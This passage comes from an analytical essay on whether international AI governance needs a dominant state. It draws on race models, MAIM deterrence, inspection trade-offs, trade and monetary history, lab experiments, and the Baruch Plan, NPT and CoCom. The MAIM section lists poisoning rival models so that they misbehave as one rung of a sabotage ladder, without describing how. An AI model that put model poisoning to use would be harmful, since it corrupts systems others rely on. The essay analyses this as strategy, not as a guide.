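A lead so large that the laggard has no hope of catching up is therefore safe, while a smaller lead can be more dangerous than a tie. If a capable and hostile laggard catches up, the shared risk falls because the laggard no longer has to cut corners to compete. A state seeking dominance has to pass through the dangerous range of smaller leads on the way, and may pass through it again when it declines. Stafford and his co-authors add that safety research can partly defeat itself, since making a very risky technology safer may tempt states to deploy it when they had been holding back.

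### Models from 2025 and 2026

In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states face a simpler choice. Each can race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause to make its work completely safe, which lowers its chance of winning. The harm from a catastrophe can be many times the value of a safe win. The table applies the paper's formulas to a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty. In the last column, the leader would win 88% of the time if both states acted alike.

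| Cost of catastrophe (value of a safe win = 1) | Two equal states | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

When the harm from a catastrophe is set at 5, having one state well ahead helps prevent a race. Two equal states might pause, but each races if it expects the other to. A state that is well ahead pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then does best to pause too, so neither has to trust the other. When the harm is set at 2, the leader still pauses, but the laggard accepts the danger and races because this raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The risk of catastrophe is then about 6%, which is better than the 15% of a mutual race but worse than the mutual pause that two equal states could have kept.

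Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the bleaker conclusion that both sides deploy even when they expect to lose by it. He assumes that the race is already under way, that the first to deploy takes nearly everything, and that a catastrophe ruins both sides equally. If the rival is going to deploy anyway, waiting does not protect a state from the catastrophe, so the risk cancels out when the state compares waiting with deploying, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

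According to Tan, cooperation can be stable in a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon if the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. They study the choice before the race begins, when restraint can still prevent it. The two results therefore differ mainly on whether one state's waiting reduces the total danger. Waiting should reduce it when the nearest rival is years from deploying, so Tan's argument applies best to a close race and poorly to a world with a dominant leader.

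Tan suggests making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the harm, or making the winner share the prize. Liability between states needs somebody to enforce it, but two equal states could agree to share a prize if each believed the other would do so after winning. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models three companies, also finds that the prize matters. In its scenario, full speed brings a 75% chance of catastrophe, and a government cap on each company's assessed risk cuts this to about 40%. Removing the contest between the companies closes most of the gap between racing and coordinating in every case the paper reports. The percentages are illustrative inputs, not estimates of the real danger.

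Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask whether rivals can slow down without a government making them. They wrote after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slowing the frontier so that safety work could catch up. Their model has two profit-seeking firms, though they think it might also apply to the United States and China. Safety knowledge grows at a steady rate, and the danger begins when the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge. Both firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, they can advance only as fast as safety knowledge does, and racing regardless is no longer a stable outcome. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can be stable.

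In the middle range, a leader's restraint depends on what it expects from the follower. In one numerical example, a leader that slows down against a rival that always races gets a payoff of 0.340, compared with 0.345 for racing. If the follower will also slow down once it has caught up, slowing down is the leader's better choice. Two firms can therefore restrain themselves without a dominant one, but they need a shared expectation of restraint, and the model doesn't explain where that expectation comes from. A leader whose AI is already too far ahead of safety knowledge keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting.

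### A lead as a budget for delay

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that is cautious lets the follower catch up. This tradeoff is easier to see when the lead is measured in months. Suppose a company or state has just finished a model, and its nearest rival needs another L months to finish an equal one. Proper testing takes four months, and the rival won't test at all.

| Lead when the model is finished | Lead after testing | Result of refusing release until the tests are done |
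|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8 months | The first model of its kind is a tested one, and the leader is still far ahead |
| 5 months | 1 month | The first model is a tested one, but the leader has almost no time to test the next |
| 2 months | The rival has had its model out for 2 months | The first model is an untested one, released by the rival |

The leader can delay by at most L months before the rival overtakes it. In the first row, the leader loses little by vetoing its own release. In the last row, it loses first place, and the veto delays the arrival of an untested model by only two months. Delays also add up across models. A leader that delays every model by four months, and does not regain the time through faster research, uses up a 12-month lead in three models.

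When a leader pauses, its lead can last longer than its length in months suggests, because the pause may also slow the follower. If the follower works at two thirds of its usual speed without new publications and products from the leader to copy, a six-month lead lasts nine months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models how long states have to respond when a rival breaks an agreement to hold back, finds that a follower that relies little on such copying erases a lead faster. In every version of the model that leaves states any time to respond, they have less of it after 24 months than at the start.

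When two developers are tied for the lead, neither can pause for testing alone without falling behind the other. But if the third-placed developer is ten months behind them, they can both pause for four months and still be six months ahead. Their lead over everyone else limits how long they can pause together. Two leaders can therefore delay for as long as a single leader with the same lead, provided each can tell that the other has stopped.

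A leader may also prevent a race by sharing knowledge. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being first brings high rewards, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between them is neither very small nor very large. A plausible explanation is that a laggard that has almost caught up has too much to give up, while a leader that is far ahead has little reason to share.

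### Two powers that can stop each other

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that major powers may soon deter each other from building destabilising AI by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Neither side begins a project that could give it lasting control over the other, because its rival could disable the project. In effect, each has a veto over the other's most dangerous activity, without a treaty or a vote. The paper contrasts this with calls for one state to seize a "strategic monopoly" through superintelligence.

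*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a ladder of such threats that starts with cyberattacks and poisoning models so that they misbehave, and ends with destroying data centres or chip supply chains. It cites the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent. According to the paper, the arrangement is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and has enough ability to sabotage it.

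The first difficulty is therefore detection, because a state cannot veto a project it doesn't know about, and projects that need less hardware are easier to hide. Fudenberg and Koh reach a related result for pacing. When the danger is moderate, restraint lasts only if rivals learn of new capabilities soon enough, because a long delay lets a cheat build a large lead before anyone responds.

Escalation is a second problem. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), argue that states may learn to protect their projects against spies and hackers, and that having missiles as the only remaining threat would be dangerously unstable. A government might wrongly doubt that its rival would risk a war over a computer program.

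The threshold for an attack is also unclear. The same data centre can train a commercial model or one meant to give its owner military dominance, and outsiders may not be able to tell which. A low threshold lets each side treat the other's ordinary business as a target, while a high one may delay the attack until the model has been copied elsewhere. Nuclear deterrence has a similar problem with preparations for war, but a nuclear strike itself is unmistakable.

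Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that they are not recommending attacks. They argue that states already have the means and the motive to threaten such projects, and that analysing this is no more a call to attack than writing about nuclear deterrence was a call for nuclear war. They treat physical strikes as a last resort and argue that MAIM, if carefully maintained, can discourage dangerous projects while preventing escalation. This reply addresses the charge of recklessness better than the charge of instability, because even if they are right about the incentives, the arrangement could fail if one side misreads a single training run.

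### What inspection gives away

Inspection would help with detection and unclear thresholds, but the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring strong enough to catch cheating may also reveal enough to help an attacker. Two states may then keep arming even though both would prefer a limit.

Suppose inspectors see some share of a country's data centres, and the probability that they catch cheating equals that share. The country gains 4 if it cheats successfully and loses 6 if it is caught, so inspectors must see more than 40% to deter it. Suppose also that a rival could destroy the country's AI capacity in one strike if it knew the location and defences of more than 60% of the sites. Any level of inspection between 40% and 60% is then both effective and safe. If knowing 30% of the sites were enough for a successful strike,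 no level of inspection would be both, and the country would refuse inspection even if it did not intend to cheat.

AI makes this trade-off severe in some ways. An inspector who checks how a cluster is being used may also learn where its power comes from, how its security works and perhaps how to steal the model. A first strike would need the same knowledge that makes MAIM's threats credible. Two states that rely on threats of sabotage therefore want to see more of each other's projects than either wants to show. Inspection is safer if it can confirm that a limit is being kept without revealing much else, or if a state has enough hidden or well-defended capacity to survive an attack.

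When one dominant state does all the inspecting, only the inspected states are exposed, and they have to trust that it won't use what it learns against them. A very weak state may lose little by agreeing, since the leader could already destroy its data centres. A rival of similar strength has the most to lose. One-sided inspection is therefore easiest to impose on weak states and hardest to impose on strong rivals, whose projects most need watching.

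When two states inspect each other, each gets information in return for what it reveals, and each can stop cooperating if the other cheats. This suits near-equals better than one-sided inspection, but it leaves both exposed. If both could win by striking first, mutual inspection would give each a reason to strike before the other did. Two powers can therefore supervise each other without a hegemon only if each could survive the other's misuse of what its inspectors learn.

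## Statistical tests, laboratory experiments and simulation games

Most tests of hegemonic stability theory concern trade and money, because governments have long kept records of both. Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, compared the rise and fall of the leading economy with three measures of openness: tariffs, the ratio of trade to national income, and how much rich countries traded within their own blocs, as France did with French West Africa. He measured power by comparing the leader with its nearest rival in income per person, total output, and shares of world trade and investment.

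| Period | Leading economy | World trade | Does the theory explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1879 | Britain, rising | Opened | Yes |
| 1880–1900 | Britain, declining | Closed modestly | Yes |
| 1900–1913 | Britain, declining further | Opened | Not fully |
| 1919–1939 | United States, rising | Closed | Not fully |
| 1945–1960 | United States, dominant | Opened | Yes |
| 1960 to mid-1970s | United States, declining | No clear turn towards closure | Not fully |

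The theory explains three of the six periods, as *Problematic Lucidity*, a retrospective on Krasner's article, also points out. Guessing each period by coin toss would do as well on average.

The years between the wars are the hardest to classify. Kindleberger argued that the United States lacked the will to lead, so there was no hegemon and the closure of trade fits the theory. Krasner measured only potential power, so he counted the period as a failure of the theory. He also doubted that American power was sufficient. In the late 1920s, the American share of world trade was 26% larger than the next country's, while Britain's had been about 100% larger in the late nineteenth century.

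The other two periods that don't fit the theory are better evidence against the claim that a regime needs a hegemon to survive. Trade grew between 1900 and 1913 although Britain's relative power was declining, and Krasner's simplest explanation is that European lenders financed other countries' purchases. After 1960, the American lead shrank without a clear return to protectionism. To account for these cases, Krasner added domestic politics to the theory. He argued that a leading state's early policies strengthen domestic groups that can then stop the government from changing course when the state's interests change.

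The periods that fit the theory have problems too. The United States kept its tariffs high throughout Britain's rise, and Krasner concluded that Britain could open trade only where it had influence. The period from 1880 to 1900 fits because he looked at whether the leader was rising or falling. Around 1890, Britain's share of world trade was still more than twice that of its nearest rival, almost the same ratio as in 1880. If the size of the lead matters more than its direction, those years count against the theory.

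### What Britain did with its power

A correlation between power and trade openness doesn't show that one caused the other. McKeown (1983), in *Hegemonic stability theory and 19th century tariff levels in Europe*, objected that the theory did not explain how a hegemon creates and maintains a regime. He found that Britain, the standard example of a nineteenth-century hegemon, generally did not behave as the theory implies.

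Krasner's own account of the period is more favourable to the theory. Britain forced India and other weak economies open, and offered European grain producers a growing market. He also thought that British military power helped secure the 1860 trade treaty with France, because Napoleon III cared more about good relations with Britain than about trade. Other European states then signed a series of tariff-cutting treaties with each other. Even on this account, Britain could not make the United States lower its tariffs or prevent Germany from raising its own in 1879.

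Britain was also pursuing freer trade in the 1780s, when several European powers were of similar strength. This policy owed much to the Earl of Shelburne, a leading minister whom Adam Smith's economics had converted to free trade. If British leaders changed their minds before Britain became dominant, the theory has the order of events wrong for its most important case. Business conditions may also explain changes in trade policy, since governments tend to protect their industries in a slump and relax that protection in a boom.

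McKeown's objection is a reason to look for specific acts of leadership in AI governance. If many countries adopt the testing standards of a state that has most of the chips, this would show hegemony only if the state pressed them to do so. They may instead have copied standards that they liked.

### Openness after the American decline

Thirteen years later, *Hegemonic stability theory: an empirical assessment* (Webb and Krasner, 1989) extended the figures into the 1980s, which gave Krasner a chance to check his expectations. By then, Krasner, Gilpin and Kindleberger had all said that the United States was losing its hegemony and had predicted that the world economy would become less open and less stable.

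| Measure | 1950s | 1970 | 1986–87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US share of the output of developed (OECD) countries | 58% | 40% | 40% |
| US share of world monetary reserves | 42% | 16% | 14% |
| Trade as a share of US output | 10% | 11% | 22% |
| Trade as a share of West German output | 29% | 40% | 58% |

American power fell sharply until about 1970 and then mostly levelled off, but trade kept growing faster than output. Tariffs almost ceased to matter among rich countries. Net international bank lending rose from $12 billion in 1964 to $1,485 billion in 1985. Other barriers to trade, such as quotas, may have increased, although Webb and Krasner found no data for a comparison with the 1950s. Exchange rates and oil prices also became less stable.

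They concluded that the evidence contradicts the theory if stability requires a hegemon and the United States was no longer one. A defender can deny that the United States had lost that position, since in 1984 the American economy was still almost twice the size of the Soviet one, its nearest competitor. The effects of losing power may also be delayed, though nobody had worked out by how long. Both replies are reasonable, but together they make the theory very hard to refute, because a defender can always say that the leader may not have declined enough or that the effects may not have arrived yet.

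Webb and Krasner took the defence based on security most seriously. Under American leadership, the countries that opened their economies to one another were nearly all US allies, so they had little reason to fear that a partner's growth would make it a military threat. The United States also restricted trade with the Soviet bloc, at a cost to its own exporters. If AI followed this pattern, a dominant United States might supply its allies with chips and agree common rules with them, but its dominance would not bring China into the same regime.

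### When power is neither concentrated nor dispersed

A state either counts as a hegemon or does not, and scholars disagree about which states qualify and when. Gilpin dates British hegemony from 1815 to 1914 and American hegemony from 1945 to about 1980. The sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein ends these two periods in 1873 and 1967, and adds a Dutch period in the seventeenth century. Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and International Trade*, tested both sets of dates on world trade between the mid-nineteenth century and 1965, allowing for wars and the growth of output. He measured trade one, three and five years after measuring power, because changes in power take time to affect trade. Only one of the six combinations of dates and delays gave statistically significant results for every variable.

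Mansfield also replaced the yes-or-no category with an index of how unequally the major powers share economic and military resources, from 0 if they are equal to 1 if one has everything. He found that trade was higher when concentration was low or high than when it was in between. A plausible explanation comes from Conybeare's point that very large importers can gain from tariffs. Small states cannot, but when there are a few large states, each is tempted to try. A single dominant state may give up that gain to keep other countries in a system that benefits it in other ways.

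The index can be almost the same with two leaders as with one, so the U-shape doesn't establish that a world with two leading AI powers is the worst case. Suppose that four states share all the world's AI compute. If two rivals have 45% each and the other two states have 5% each, the index is 0.46. If one plausible hegemon has 60% and the other three states divide the rest equally, it is 0.47. Mansfield's result shows that a little more concentration need not help, but it doesn't identify the number of leaders that works best.

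Later research studied regions rather than the whole world. Allen (2016), in *The Influence of Regional Power Distributions on Interdependence*, argues that worldwide concentration of power does not work well as the main predictor of freer trade, and that the distribution of power within regions deserves more attention. *Centers of Gravity* argues that trade is cheaper in regions where one state has most of the military power, partly because its weaker neighbours can spend less on their armies. If that is right, a state that dominates its region can help even if no state dominates the world. It is less clear what would count as a region for AI, since models cross borders easily and the chip supply chain runs through several continents. The nearest equivalent may be a group of countries that buy from the same supplier.

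### Money, and punishment that hurts the punisher

International monetary systems are another test, because every member has to limit its own policies to keep the system stable. In *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, Eichengreen (1987) examined the gold standard before 1914, the failed attempt to restore it between the wars, and the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates that the United States led after 1944. He asked whether British market power had made the prewar gold standard stable, and whether American market power had done the same for Bretton Woods.

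He concluded that a dominant country sometimes helped, but that simple versions of the theory cannot explain how much the systems depended on negotiation and collaboration, even at the height of British and American power. In 1890, for example, the failing bank Barings threatened to set off a panic in London. The Bank of England, supposedly the world's lender of last resort, borrowed gold from the Bank of France and obtained more from Russia.

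Eichengreen also built a model in which dominance makes punishment less credible. Suppose two countries have fixed their exchange rates. Either can devalue, which makes its exports cheaper and moves output worth 4 from the other country to itself. Each devaluation also causes disruption costing 6, which the two countries bear in proportion to their size.

If they are equal, each bears 3 of that cost. A country that devalues alone gains 1 and its partner loses 7. The partner can cut its loss to 6 by devaluing in return, so it retaliates and both lose 6. Both countries know this, so neither devalues first.

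Now suppose that one country has nine tenths of the combined economy. If the small country devalues, it gains 3.4 and the large country loses 9.4. Retaliation would raise the large country's loss to 10.8, because it bears nearly all the extra disruption, so it does nothing and the small country goes unpunished. The large country can be relied on to keep the agreement itself, but not to punish others for breaking it.

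Whether this happens in AI depends on the punishment. A state that responds to cheating by abandoning a shared limit on dangerous models is like the large country in the example, because the extra danger harms it too. But a state that cuts off chip sales loses one customer, while the buyer may lose most of its supply. So a dominant chip supplier can threaten a small buyer much more credibly than Eichengreen's model suggests.

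He also found that a leader can erode its power by using it. Under Bretton Woods, the United States supplied the dollars that other countries needed, but its promise to exchange them for gold became less believable as those countries held more of them. The United States ended that promise in 1971. A state that rewards cooperation with advanced chips could face a similar problem, because every shipment helps the recipient become more independent.

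### Why two centuries give so little evidence

Consecutive years in two centuries of annual figures are not separate tests of the theory. Britain was dominant in 1851 for much the same reasons as in 1850, and most of its trade treaties were still in force. The British period, the gap between the wars and the American period therefore count as only three observations. If hegemony had no effect and each period had an even chance of being open or closed to trade, all three would still fit the theory one time in eight. Wallerstein's Dutch period would add a fourth, but its records are far poorer and its economies were very different.

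Much else changed between the periods. The closed period included a depression and the aftermath of a world war, while the open period that followed had nuclear weapons, new international institutions and a common enemy. A researcher who tries to control for all of these soon has more possible explanations than hegemons to test them on. Mansfield's data included only four observations after the Second World War, too few to analyze the American period separately.

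More detailed data cannot make up for the small number of cases, because they describe the same few leaders more closely. Regional comparisons add cases, but they change the question from whether the world needs a leader to whether a region does. The statistical evidence counts against the claims that dominance is sufficient or always necessary, but it is too weak to show how much dominance helps. It would be unwise to apply a number from it to AI.

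### Groups in the laboratory

In a typical public-goods game, each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund and divides it among everyone, including those who gave nothing, so each player is tempted to let the others pay.

*Public Goods Provision and Punishment in Privileged Groups* (Reuben and Riedl, 2009) compared ordinary groups with what Olson called privileged groups, in which one member gains from paying for the public good even if no one else does. That member stands in for the benevolent hegemon. In some games, players could also pay to reduce the earnings of others. Although one member had a selfish reason to give, privileged groups were worse than ordinary groups at using punishment to raise everyone's contributions. Their players aimed less of it at the worst free-riders, and the players they did punish raised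 their contributions by less.

Equals may find it easier to agree on what a fair contribution is. When one member profits from paying, the others can reasonably think that it should pay and that they owe less. This makes it less likely that a leader's contribution will draw in other countries. A government that already gains from funding AI safety tests may end up paying for them alone.

In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) let groups of four create a body that enforces contributions to a public good. Players first chose whether to join, then those who joined decided whether to bring the body into force. It bound only its members, so outsiders could still benefit without contributing. Groups often formed such bodies, which raised both cooperation and earnings. No player had more power than the others, so the result is direct evidence that equals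 can agree to bind themselves.

The experiment also exposed a weakness in Snidal's argument that a few states can replace a hegemon. Suppose every unit a player contributes returns 0.4 units to each of the four players. If three players contribute one unit each, each of them gets back 1.2 units and so profits even if the fourth gives nothing. In theory the three should go ahead, but players were unwilling to set up a body that let someone free-ride, even when refusing cost them money. A coalition of AI powers might likewise reject rules that benefit its members because the rules would also benefit a rival outside it.

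Enforcement in these games was perfect, however, because the experimenter's rules made members contribute. Governments have no such outside authority, and the argument that they need a hegemon is largely that it would do the enforcing. The experiment shows that equals will choose enforcement when someone else provides it, which is easier than providing it themselves.

In *Veto Power in Committees* (2010), Kagel, Sung and Winter ran a laboratory experiment in which committees of three bargained over how to divide a sum of money. In some committees, one member could block any division but could not impose one. Those committees took longer to decide and reached less consensus than committees without a veto. The veto also gave its holder considerably more power when proposing a division, and the other members were much more willing to compromise than the holder was.

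This resembles a veto over rules more than a veto over activity. Delay was a pure loss in the experiment, because the money was worth less the longer the committee argued. In AI, delay leaves the existing rule in place, so it holds back dangerous models if developers already need permission and favours the developers if they do not. All three players in the experiment also had a seat on the committee, whereas a powerful state can refuse to join a body whose voting rules it dislikes.

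### Simulation games about AI

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams represent governments and AI companies as the technology advances. The paper draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years.

International agreements emerged repeatedly in these games, and so did challenges to their robustness. The facilitators regard cooperation as crucial for avoiding catastrophe and races as destabilising. They also report that companies' interests were hard to reconcile with those of their governments, and that cybersecurity was critical. Theft can shrink a technological lead without any change in chips or spending, so a state that looks dominant in one round may not be in the next. Unexpected crises sometimes completely changed the course of a game.

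Players in these games can still negotiate when they imagine themselves in a race, which is evidence against the view that rivalry makes agreement impossible. The games are much weaker evidence about whether a leader is needed. To test that, organisers would have to run many games, assign one dominant power to some groups and equal powers to others, and compare how long the agreements lasted. Facilitators' impressions cannot replace this comparison, because people remember dramatic games best. Players also know the game will end in a few hours, so they may take risks that a government would avoid or make concessions that no parliament would ratify.

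### Whom the public trusts to regulate AI

A dominant state can enforce rules more easily if people elsewhere accept its leadership. The Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025 for *How People Around the World View AI*. In the median country, 53% trusted the European Union to regulate the use of AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China.

The United States and China, the two states with the best claim to dominance in AI, were therefore less trusted than the EU, a union of 27 countries with far fewer leading developers. This does not mean that most people want the EU to control advanced AI. The question was about regulating AI's use, which brings to mind privacy and consumer protection more readily than the power to stop a training run, and it did not ask people to choose between one state, an alliance, the United Nations and companies. Still, the low figures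 for the United States and China suggest that either would have to rely more on pressure or payment than on goodwill if it tried to set the rules alone.

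## Earlier technologies governed with and without a dominant state

Unlike trade figures, the history of particular technologies can show who proposed a rule, who could have blocked it, and what governments did once the balance of power had changed. This section compares five cases: atomic energy in 1946, the later effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, Western controls on exports to the Soviet bloc, communications satellites, and the internet's central list of domains. For each case, the relevant facts are whether one state was dominant, who held a veto and over what, whether a regime formed, and what ended it if it did not last.

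### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. Advisers under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, head of the government's largest power utility, had designed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mining to the production of bomb material. This would make inspection easier, because any government running such a plant itself would obviously be breaking the rules. Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's negotiator, presented a version of the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed that the authority also license all less dangerous atomic work, which would have given it a veto over atomic activity in every country,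 including the United States.

Baruch's own addition was a proposal to remove the UN Security Council veto on punishing atomic violations, such as seizing one of the authority's plants. Under the UN Charter, any of the council's five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) can block the punishment of a state. Wu (1972) calls the proposal a significant departure from earlier American policy in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress. When governments negotiated the Charter, the United States had supported the veto because it refused to let other countries order American troops into action.

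Baruch argued that the change was needed for speed. He warned that a country that seized a plant might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which would leave no time to argue about the response. Acheson and Lilienthal's advisers also expected about a year's warning, but they thought this was long enough for other countries to go to war with ordinary weapons and bomb the plant. They unanimously opposed writing punishments into the plan. According to Time's *International Faces to the Sun*, delegates received the speech warmly but privately called the veto clause unrealistic.

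Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed taking the steps in the opposite order. According to the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report from the time, he proposed destroying existing bombs within three months and passing laws against violators within six.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First | The authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and takes control of them | States ban the production and use of atomic weapons |
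| Next | It takes over dangerous plants in stages, and its staff can enter every country | States destroy their bombs |
| Last | Once control works, the United States stops making bombs, disposes of its stock and shares its know-how | States set up a system of supervision |
| Punishment | The Security Council decides without a veto | Each state punishes violators on its own territory, and the Council keeps its veto |

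Each side proposed an order of steps that protected itself if the process broke down halfway. Under the American order, the Soviet Union would already have opened its mines and plants to foreigners while the United States still had its bombs. The Soviet order would have had the United States destroy its bombs with no way of checking whether anyone else was building them. The United States had also sent most of its soldiers home, while the Soviet Union had kept large armies. Baruch never gave a date for the last step, and Acheson had stressed that the plan did not oblige the United States to stop making bombs when the authority began work. In July, less than a month after the talks opened, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini in the Pacific, which Wu thinks may have made its promises less believable.

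At the end of 1946, the commission voted ten to none to approve a report based largely on the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan would have limited the veto, but it needed the consent of the Soviet Union, which used its own veto to block the commission's reports in the Security Council in 1948. The General Assembly endorsed the plan by 40 votes to 6, but its resolution was not binding.

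The American monopoly did not produce agreement partly because it was temporary. American estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb ranged from 5 to 25 years, but it tested one in 1949. Wu argues that the long estimates encouraged the United States to think it could insist on its own terms. Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which also quotes Gromyko as later saying that Stalin would certainly not have given up his own bomb. Signing the plan would have required the Soviet Union to stop its programme a few years before it could match the United States.

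Having the bomb also did not let the United States control anyone else's work. To do that, it would have had to attack a recent ally or cut off something Soviet scientists needed. It tried the second through a joint trust with Britain, which bought up uranium around the world from 1944, but the Soviet Union found ore at home and in the parts of Europe its army occupied. The United States had a product nobody else could make yet, which gave it less control over other countries than a supply nobody else could replace would have.

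Baruch's rule would have applied equally to every state, but the United States could expect to win most of the votes. Most members of the General Assembly were closer to the United States than to the Soviet Union, as the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* points out, so a body without a veto must have looked to Soviet leaders like a body under American control.

It is less clear that the veto clause itself sank the plan. The historian Bernhard Bechhoefer, whom Wu cites, thinks the clause let the Soviet Union oppose the plan "for the wrong reason", because the argument moved from atomic control to the basic relationship between the great powers. In 1947 the Soviet Union offered to let the control agency decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases", and Bechhoefer believes the United States missed a chance to explore what that meant. The Soviet Union later offered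 to let the ban and the controls take effect at the same time, according to a record in the National Library of New Zealand. Stalin's bomb programme makes it doubtful that either offer would have led to a treaty. In the Department of Energy's account, a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control.

The failure of the Baruch Plan is strong evidence that a dominant state is not sufficient. A defender of the theory can reply that the United States was not really a hegemon, even though it alone had the bomb, because it could not stop the Soviet Union from building one. By that standard, a lead in AI models does not make a state a hegemon either.

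### Two rivals and the spread of nuclear weapons

Two decades later, the same two rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, built a nuclear regime together. They submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, and the treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It let the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons. Every other member promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, in return for help with peaceful uses of nuclear energy and a promise to negotiate on disarmament.

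Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, treat the regime as a bargain between the superpowers more than a bargain among all its members. To see why two rivals might make such a deal, suppose each superpower loses 2 in goodwill by keeping its own allies from getting nuclear weapons, and gains 3 if the other does the same. Neither will act alone, but both gain 1 if they act together. In Snidal's terms, this is a k-group of two. The Soviet Union worried most about West Germany, and the United States dropped its plan for a NATO nuclear fleet in which West Germans would have served. In 1977 the Soviet Union warned the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test, and South Africa abandoned the preparations under pressure from several governments.

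The historian Francis Gavin gives more weight to the United States. In *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015), he argues that a central aim of American strategy throughout the period was to stop other countries, including friendly ones, from getting the bomb. Its methods included alliances, sanctions, export controls and sometimes threats. For example, the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both relied on it for protection, to give up work that could have led to a bomb. Backovsky and Bryson add that the United States still dominates efforts to secure nuclear power, waste and weapons through its Energy Department's spending.

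The two accounts are compatible. The superpowers' bargain explains why a treaty could form between enemies, and American pressure explains much of what happened afterwards, especially among American allies, many of which had the industry to build a bomb. The regime also survived the shift from two superpowers to one, and its members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995. This history shows that a regime for a dangerous technology can begin without a single dominant state, but not that one could begin among many equals, because the two founders were far stronger than everyone else.

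The regime kept the veto that Baruch had wanted to abolish. The agency's board can report a violation to the Security Council, where any permanent member can block punishment. After North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty and then tested a bomb in 2006, the Council voted unanimously for sanctions. But in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions. Amending the treaty is even harder. It requires a majority of members that includes all five nuclear-weapon states and every member then sitting on the agency's board. More than 30 governments can therefore each block an amendment, and the members have never adopted one.

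Nine states have nuclear weapons today. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 in the 1970s. The difference does not measure the effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because many of the countries he had in mind might never have wanted a bomb. Israel, India and Pakistan, which did want one, stayed outside the treaty.

### Export controls by consensus

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used a committee in Paris, known as CoCom, to agree on goods they would not sell to the Soviet bloc or China. The committee began work around the start of 1950 and had 17 members by the end. It had no treaty and no power to punish anyone. Each government enforced the shared lists through its own export licences.

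CoCom decided by consensus, so every member had a veto over both rules and activity. A member that wanted more trade could block the addition of a product to the list, while one that wanted less could block another member's request to sell a listed product as an exception. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States used this second veto to block almost all exceptions for the Soviet Union.

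The United States also had leverage that did not depend on votes. In the early 1950s its allies needed American aid, and under a 1951 law countries that sold embargoed goods could lose that aid, though presidents preferred to make exceptions. Later, companies abroad needed an American licence to re-export goods that contained American parts or technology. A European firm could therefore need American permission for a sale that its own government had approved.

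*Economic Containment* (1992), the political scientist Michael Mastanduno's history of the committee, describes a long dispute over how broad the embargo should be, with the United States usually wanting a broader one than its allies. Britain pressed successfully for shorter lists in 1954, and in 1957 it stopped applying the stricter rules for China. The sharpest clash came in 1982, when European companies were supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The Reagan administration had failed to win its allies' support for stopping the project, so it ordered foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies to stop deliveries. European governments told their companies to honour the contracts, and the United States gave way within five months. American technology gave Washington a legal veto, but the administration was unwilling to accept the consequences of using it against its closest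 allies.

Enforcement was also uneven. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine of Japan shipped advanced milling machines to the Soviet Union by describing them as simpler models, and the Norwegian state company Kongsberg supplied the computer controls. American officials said the machines helped Soviet shipyards make quieter submarine propellers, though Soviet submarines had already begun to get quieter. The deal became public only in 1987. Two companies in two allied countries were enough to defeat a control that the other members were observing.

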